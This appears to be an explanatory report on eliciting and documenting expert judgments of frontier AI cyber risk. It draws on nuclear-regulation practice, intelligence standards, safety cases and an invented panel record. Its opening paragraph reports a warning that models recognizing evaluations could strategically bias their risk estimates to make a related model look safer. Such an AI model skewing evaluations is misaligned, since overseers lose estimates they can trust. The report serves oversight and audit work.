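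Jackson and colleagues warn that as models get better at recognizing evaluations, their estimates could become strategically biased, for example to make a related model look safer. They present this as a future risk and do not claim to have observed it. Organizers could test for favoritism by giving a panel the same evidence about a model twice, with the model attributed once to the developer of the panel's base model and once to a competitor. If the risk estimates are consistently lower when the base model's developer is named, the panel should not judge that developer's models.

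### Rehearsing a human panel

For now, the best use of simulated experts is to test questions before human experts see them. Giarimpampa and colleagues also recommend them for trying out surveys and generating hypotheses, but not for replacing experts. An organizer could run a draft question on several base models, look for answers that cluster around different starting figures, then rewrite the question and run it again the same afternoon. The ransom ambiguity was found this way, but only after the human study was over.

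Models sometimes stumble over wording that people understand, as happened in the ransom case, where the nine human experts understood the question. Such a false alarm adds little more than a sentence of explanation. The opposite error is more serious. Five personas with the same training may all miss an ambiguity that a working penetration tester would notice, so organizers still need to try the questions on a few people.

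They can also use simulated panels to see which evidence affects the estimates. Lorenz and Fritz repeated a study of rising sea levels, adding observations published after the original panel had finished, and the GPT-5.1 panel's medians fell by 11% to 28%. A cyber organizer could similarly add the Zero Energy result to the file on GPT-6 Astra and compare the estimates before and after. A large change would be a reason to ask the human experts to reconsider, but it would not replace their answers.

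Organizers should withhold the simulated estimates from the human experts until the experts have recorded their own, to avoid anchoring them. They should also leave the simulated estimates out of the pooled verdict, since otherwise an organizer could outvote nine people by running ten more personas. Jackson and colleagues add that policymakers may distrust even accurate estimates from models, and they favor combining automated estimates with human oversight.

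Such a combination could be useful for SaferAI's eight simulated scenarios. Each expert on the human panel made 50 estimates, all for a single scenario. A new panel could instead estimate a random sample of about six factors from each of the other eight. The experts would have more background to read, but the organizers would learn whether simulated and human estimates also match closely on probabilities and poorly on counts for phishing, espionage and attacks on infrastructure.

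## Recording the reasoning so that it can be audited

An outsider who doubts a panel's verdict should be able to recompute it from the individual estimates, see which evidence changed those estimates, and find out who disagreed and why. In SaferAI's malware pilot, Murray and colleagues came fairly close to this standard, since a reader can restore the two excluded experts' estimates and recalculate the averages. However, they decided on the exclusions after seeing the answers. An auditor would prefer an exclusion rule set before the estimates were collected, and results calculated with and without the excluded experts.

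### What nuclear regulators learned

In the mid-1970s, the US government's Reactor Safety Study estimated the risk of reactor accidents, relying heavily on expert judgment where data were missing. In 1978, a review committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis complained that the calculations were very hard to follow. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later updated the work in NUREG-1150, a study of severe accidents at five plants. In 1987, another committee, led by Herbert Kouts, criticized how an early draft of that study used expert opinion.

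The analysts responded with a formal process for eliciting and documenting judgments, which *Use of expert judgment in NUREG--1150* describes as one of the study's major contributions. They chose experts with diverse opinions, wrote a statement of each issue and trained the experts to give probabilities. The experts prepared their own analyses and discussed them before giving any estimates. NRC expected the study to play a large part in its policy on severe accidents, so it also commissioned the *Special committee review of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's severe accident risks report*, a peer review of the 1989 draft.

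A few years later, NRC had to consider how the Department of Energy was using experts to assess Yucca Mountain, a proposed site for nuclear waste. Kotra, Lee and colleagues (1996) recount in *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation* that NRC staff faulted the department for relying too much on expert judgment in place of measurements and analysis. Critics also objected that almost all the experts were the department's own scientists and contractors, with little or no outside review. An AI developer whose own staff judge its model invites the same criticism.

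Kotra and colleagues were particularly worried that elicitation could become "an inappropriate justification to avoid gathering additional objective data". This could easily happen with AI. A company might ask a panel whether a model can escape a browser's sandbox when it could test the model with the sandbox on. The record should therefore list the tests that could have answered the question and explain why nobody ran them.

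### The SSHAC guidelines

Two large studies in the 1980s relied on experts to estimate the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States, and their average results differed significantly. NRC, the Department of Energy and an industry research institute then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which published guidelines in 1997 on how such studies should use experts. The 2018 version is NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*.

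The guidelines give every participant a role. Resource experts present data impartially, while proponent experts argue for a particular model, which may be their own. A separate team evaluates what they present and builds the final model, including its uncertainty. On a panel assessing an AI system's cyber risk, someone defending a benchmark they created would be a proponent expert, and a tester describing what happened in testing would be a resource expert.

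There are four study levels. At Level 1, a small team works mostly from available information, and at Level 2 it also consults outside specialists. A Level 3 team holds at least three workshops, on the data, on competing models and on its own preliminary results. Level 4 has similar workshops, but several experts or teams each build a complete model and a facilitator combines them. Cost and effort increase most between Levels 2 and 3. After the Fukushima disaster, operators of American nuclear plants used Level 3 studies to reassess their earthquake hazards. An AI developer could use a small panel for a minor update and a full one for the first model that comes close to a threshold.

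SSHAC reviewers follow the study from beginning to end, whereas ordinary peer reviewers read a finished report, when changes are harder to make. SSHAC reviewers attend the workshops and send written comments, and the team's written replies go into the record. They then write a closure letter stating whether the team followed the procedure and justified its technical choices. They don't have to agree with the resulting model. The NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can prove that a team has captured the full range of defensible views, so confidence in the result depends on the procedure and the reviewers' endorsement.

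The team has to document the data and models it rejected as well as those it used. It also prepares a hazard input document, which lists every model, weight and parameter in the calculation, without discussion, so that a regulator can repeat it. This format would suit SaferAI's ransomware study well. One file would contain each expert's ranges, the fitted curves and the formula.

NRC's 2024 *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* adapts these practices to other subjects and reports problems from trial projects. In one, analysts fitted a standard curve to the experts' answers because the risk software could use it easily. The curve may sometimes have hidden two separate peaks that reflected competing views among the experts. In another, the sponsor's representatives joined the technical discussion, and the experts felt pressured. A record should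 therefore include the raw answers and the names of everyone present.

### Likelihood and confidence in intelligence reports

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies concluded in a classified report that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. Inspectors later found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear program. The classified report recorded that the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear program, but a public version left out many of the caveats. Congress called for common analytic standards in 2004. The agencies adopted them in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which they revised in 2015.

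ICD 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, distinguish evidence from assumptions and judgments, consider alternatives, and keep likelihood separate from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen, and the directive assigns percentage ranges to the words for it, such as 55–80% for "likely". Confidence concerns the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment. Analysts may not state both in the same sentence, because readers can easily mistake high confidence for high probability.

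Suppose one panel estimates a model's success rate at 30% because the model succeeded in 30 of 100 fair runs, and another panel gives the same figure for a different model that succeeded in 3 of 10. One more successful run would raise the first rate to 30.7% and the second to 36.4%, so the first estimate deserves more confidence. OpenAI's phrase "cannot rule out" does not separate the estimate from the confidence it deserves, because it could mean either that the probability was low or that the evidence was poor.

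### Safety cases

Even a complete list of evidence and estimates may not explain how they support the verdict. To explain this, engineers in several industries use a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and developers are supposed to maintain them from the start of a system's development until its retirement.

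*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) presents a template for cyber risk in which the developer argues that the model could not cause unacceptable harm even without safeguards. The template divides this claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough for evidence to support it directly. It also includes defeaters, which are reasons why part of the argument might fail.

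The first division is between conventional and novel attacks. For conventional attacks, the developer identifies combinations of attacker, method and target, and tests at least the combinations that require the simplest abilities. If the model can't help with these, it probably can't help with harder attacks. In the worked example, the developer claims that the model can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. Since nobody can test this directly, the developer substitutes a claim about scores on capture-the-flag tasks. One defeater is that commercial pressure might lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on.

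A developer can't list novel attacks in advance, so this part of the argument depends on monitoring after release. The developer also needs protocols for revising the safety case when threats change and for taking the model offline in an emergency. The defeaters are that harm may occur faster than anyone can respond and that developers have strong reasons not to withdraw a product.

Expert estimates matter most where the developer substitutes one claim for another. A low CTF score supports the claim about infrastructure only if the tasks predict real ability and the passing score is set correctly. Goemans and colleagues suggest supporting this with experiments or by asking experts how well each type of attacker would do on the tasks. The malware pilot's estimates would also fit here, because they link puzzle-solving to success in a crime. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues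 also propose using the results of a whole risk model to support the claim that the developer has identified and estimated all the key hazards.

The template is no use for a model that meets OpenAI's Critical threshold, because the developer can't argue that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm. The developer would have to argue instead that its safeguards prevent the harm, and a panel might estimate how often criminals would get past them.

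### Confidence in a safety case

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either supported or not, and leave probabilities to later research. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, took up the question using part of the same template. The part had seven components, all of which had to hold. For 95% confidence in its conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component. They calculated this in two ways:

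product: 0.993 × 0.993 × … (seven times) ≈ 0.95

sum of doubts: 7 × 0.7% ≈ 5%

If an argument has seven components and experts have 95% confidence in each, the product is only 70%. Raising the product to 95% would require about 99.3% confidence in each component. Few experts could justify that for a claim about what criminals will do with a new model, and a complete safety case has many more than seven components. Barrett and colleagues note that the result depends on the structure of the argument. Separate arguments for the same claim can increase confidence. If two independent arguments each had a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both were wrong would be 1%.

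Barrett and colleagues distinguish the probability stated in a claim from confidence in the argument for that claim, much as ICD 203 separates likelihood from confidence. For example, a developer might claim that a model has less than a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, and be 90% confident in its argument. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to produce credible numbers but thought that trying improved the safety case. They recommend having outsiders search for defeaters, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

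### A record for an invented model

In this example, a developer plans to release Model K in February 2027. It has decided to restrict the model to vetted users if a six-person panel assigns the event in the first row a probability above 10%. The table shows the full record, before the organizers decide what to publish.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question as asked | What is the probability that Model K, given only an objective, takes over a new cyber range with live defenders in at least one of five runs? Each run can last 48 hours and cost $1,000. The safeguards are off. |
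| Test not run | The range will not be ready until April. |
| Evidence file | The experts used version 1 for their first estimates and version 2 for their final ones. Version 2 adds row 14: in its only success on an older range, the model used a password that a technician had left there by mistake. |
| Experts and interests | Six names and employers. Expert 4 tested another model for the developer in 2025. Expert 6's employer sells protection against AI-driven attacks. |
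| Pooling rule | Arithmetic mean with equal weights, counting anything below 1% as 1%. The organizers chose it on January 8, four days before the first estimates. |
| Result | 13%, above the cutoff of 10% |
| Dissent | Expert 6 thinks the older test ended too early, because two of the failed runs were still making progress. The others reply that live defenders would have stopped both. |
| Decision | The developer's safety committee restricted the release on January 22. |
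| Expiry date | July 22, 2027 |
| Triggers for review | The range produces a result, someone builds much better software around the model, criminals use it in a serious attack, or a row of the evidence file turns out to be wrong. |

The record also contains each expert's estimates and reasons, summarized here.

| Expert | First estimate | Final estimate | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
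| 1. Penetration tester | 5% | 5% | – |
| 2. Network defender | 3% | 5% | Expert 6's argument about the failed runs |
| 3. Threat analyst | 10% | 8% | Row 14 |
| 4. AI evaluator | 20% | 10% | Row 14 |
| 5. Forecaster | 10% | 8% | Row 14 |
| 6. Exploit developer | 60% | 42% | Row 14 |
| Mean | 18% | 13% | |

An auditor can check the result by adding the final estimates and dividing by six. The four experts who cited row 14 lowered the mean by 5.3 points, and Expert 2 raised it by 0.3, so the auditor should check row 14 first. If the logs showed that the model had taken over the older range before it found the password, the organizers would have to consult those four experts again.

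The verdict also depends on Expert 6's estimate. Without it, the mean would have been 7.2% and the developer would not have restricted the model. Expert 6's employer would benefit from a frightening verdict, so the auditor should read the argument about the unfinished runs closely and compare it with the logs. The date when the pooling rule was chosen also matters, because pooling by the median would have given 8%, which is below the cutoff.

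In its 2024 guidance, NRC recommends asking the experts how long their results will remain valid and what should prompt an update. Under the SSHAC guidelines, when new information appears, analysts first carry out a small Level 1 study and compare it with the existing one. They may then keep the existing study, revise one component or replace the whole study. Similarly, a developer could have two people spend a few days on the new evidence before it reconvenes a panel. NRC expects a good earthquake study to remain stable for a reasonable period. A verdict on an AI model could be out of date within weeks if someone writes better software for the model, so six months may be too long to rely on one.

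### Legal duties and published documents

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models send a report on each one to the AI Office, the EU's regulator. The nearest US equivalent, a California law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a general safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. The table compares these rules with OpenAI's September 1 announcement about Astra.

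| Part of the record | EU code | California law | OpenAI's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold or standard for acceptable risk | Required | Required in the framework | Included |
| Test evidence | Results, with sample inputs and outputs | Summary of risk assessments and results | Selected results |
| How the developer reached its decision | Description, including any outside input | General process, and the role of outside evaluators | "We" |
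| Individual estimates | Not required | Not required | None |
| Dissent | Not required | Not required | None |
| When the judgment would stop holding | Foreseeable conditions, with later updates | New report if the developer substantially modifies the model | None |

The EU code comes closest to requiring a record like the one for Model K, because a developer must explain why it considers the risk acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. But most of the report goes to the regulator, and the public may see only a summary. A developer could comply with both sets of rules without disclosing that its experts were split five to four.

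System cards contain far more technical detail than short announcements, and a panel could take much of its evidence file from them. OpenAI's card for Astra does not include individual judgments, but a developer that had already convened a panel could add them to its card with little extra work.

### Secrecy about exploits

A complete record could help attackers. When OpenAI announced its verdict on Astra, it was still reporting two zero-days found in the tests to the software's maintainers. Publishing the exploits then would have put users at risk.

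The usual answer is to put the product's name and the exploit in a sealed annex that only a regulator or a vetted auditor can read. The public version of the evidence file would still state the kind of target, which protections were on, how many attempts the model had and how much a person helped. Each annex entry should have its own release date, such as 90 days after a fix becomes available, because most flaws stop being secret once the maintainer has repaired them. Some entries would have to stay sealed for longer, including any that describe a general method of attack that no patch can stop.

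California's law already has a similar arrangement. Developers may remove information from their published reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the complete version for five years.

The public has to trust whoever reads a sealed annex, so that person should not depend on the developer for work. The organizers also need to make sure that nobody uses the annex to hide facts that are merely awkward. A probability of 42% doesn't help an attacker, so the need to keep exploits secret doesn't justify hiding estimates or dissent. The public version should also keep every caveat that affects the verdict, which the public report on Iraq did not do.

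### Names and candor

NRC's 2024 guidance recommends publishing the experts' names and backgrounds and documenting what each contributed. The reasons it gives are that experts should stand behind their judgments and that users want to know where the information comes from. Experts may also take more care over an estimate that carries their name.

Anonymity helps because experts may avoid giving an honest estimate if it could lose them a contract or embarrass their employer. This is a serious concern in AI security, where a few developers provide much of the work. The malware pilot's organizers reached a reasonable compromise: they named the participants who agreed to be named, but published the estimates under numbers. The organizers could put the key linking names to numbers in the sealed annex, so that an auditor could check whether experts with a stake in the result gave unusual answers.

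Numbers protect people poorly on a small panel. Anyone who knew that Model K's panel had only one threat analyst could identify that person's estimates from the table, so the public version would have to omit the job titles. Publishing the result with and without interested experts can also give someone away. If the organizers reported a mean of 13% for all six experts and 7.2% without Expert 6, a reader could calculate the missing estimate:

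6 × 13% − 5 × 7.2% = 42%

The public has a good reason to know that a verdict depends on the estimate of someone with a commercial interest, even if disclosing this reveals who it is. The fairest solution is probably for the experts to agree, before the panel begins, that their estimates will stay anonymous unless removing one person's estimate would reverse the verdict. In that case, the organizers may disclose that person's interests. Some people would decline to take part on those terms, and the organizers should record how many.

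### Reasons written after the fact

People often reach a judgment quickly and find reasons for it later. If experts write their explanations after the discussion, they may unintentionally borrow a colleague's argument or leave out the reason that first persuaded them. Once the organizers know the final judgment, they may also make the reasoning behind it look neater than it was.

Experts should attach two or three sentences of reasoning to their private first estimates. This reasoning should refer to rows of the evidence file. When experts revise an estimate, they should add a new entry with the time and the reason and leave the old one in place.

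To prove that nobody changed the first estimates later, the organizers can publish a hash of the file containing them before the discussion starts. A hash is a short string that a standard program calculates from a file, and changing one character in the file produces a completely different string. An auditor who later receives the file can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one. Before calculating the hash, the organizers should add a long random string to the file. Otherwise, if the file contained little more than one expert's percentage, an outsider could hash every possible answer and see which one matched.

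Experts should explain their first estimate only briefly. The NRC advises SSHAC teams not to document their preliminary models in detail in the project report, because experts who have put a lot of work into an early version may be reluctant to change it. Experts can write a full explanation after their final estimate, as long as the first estimate stays in the record. If the two estimates differ, a reviewer can ask why while the expert still remembers the discussion.
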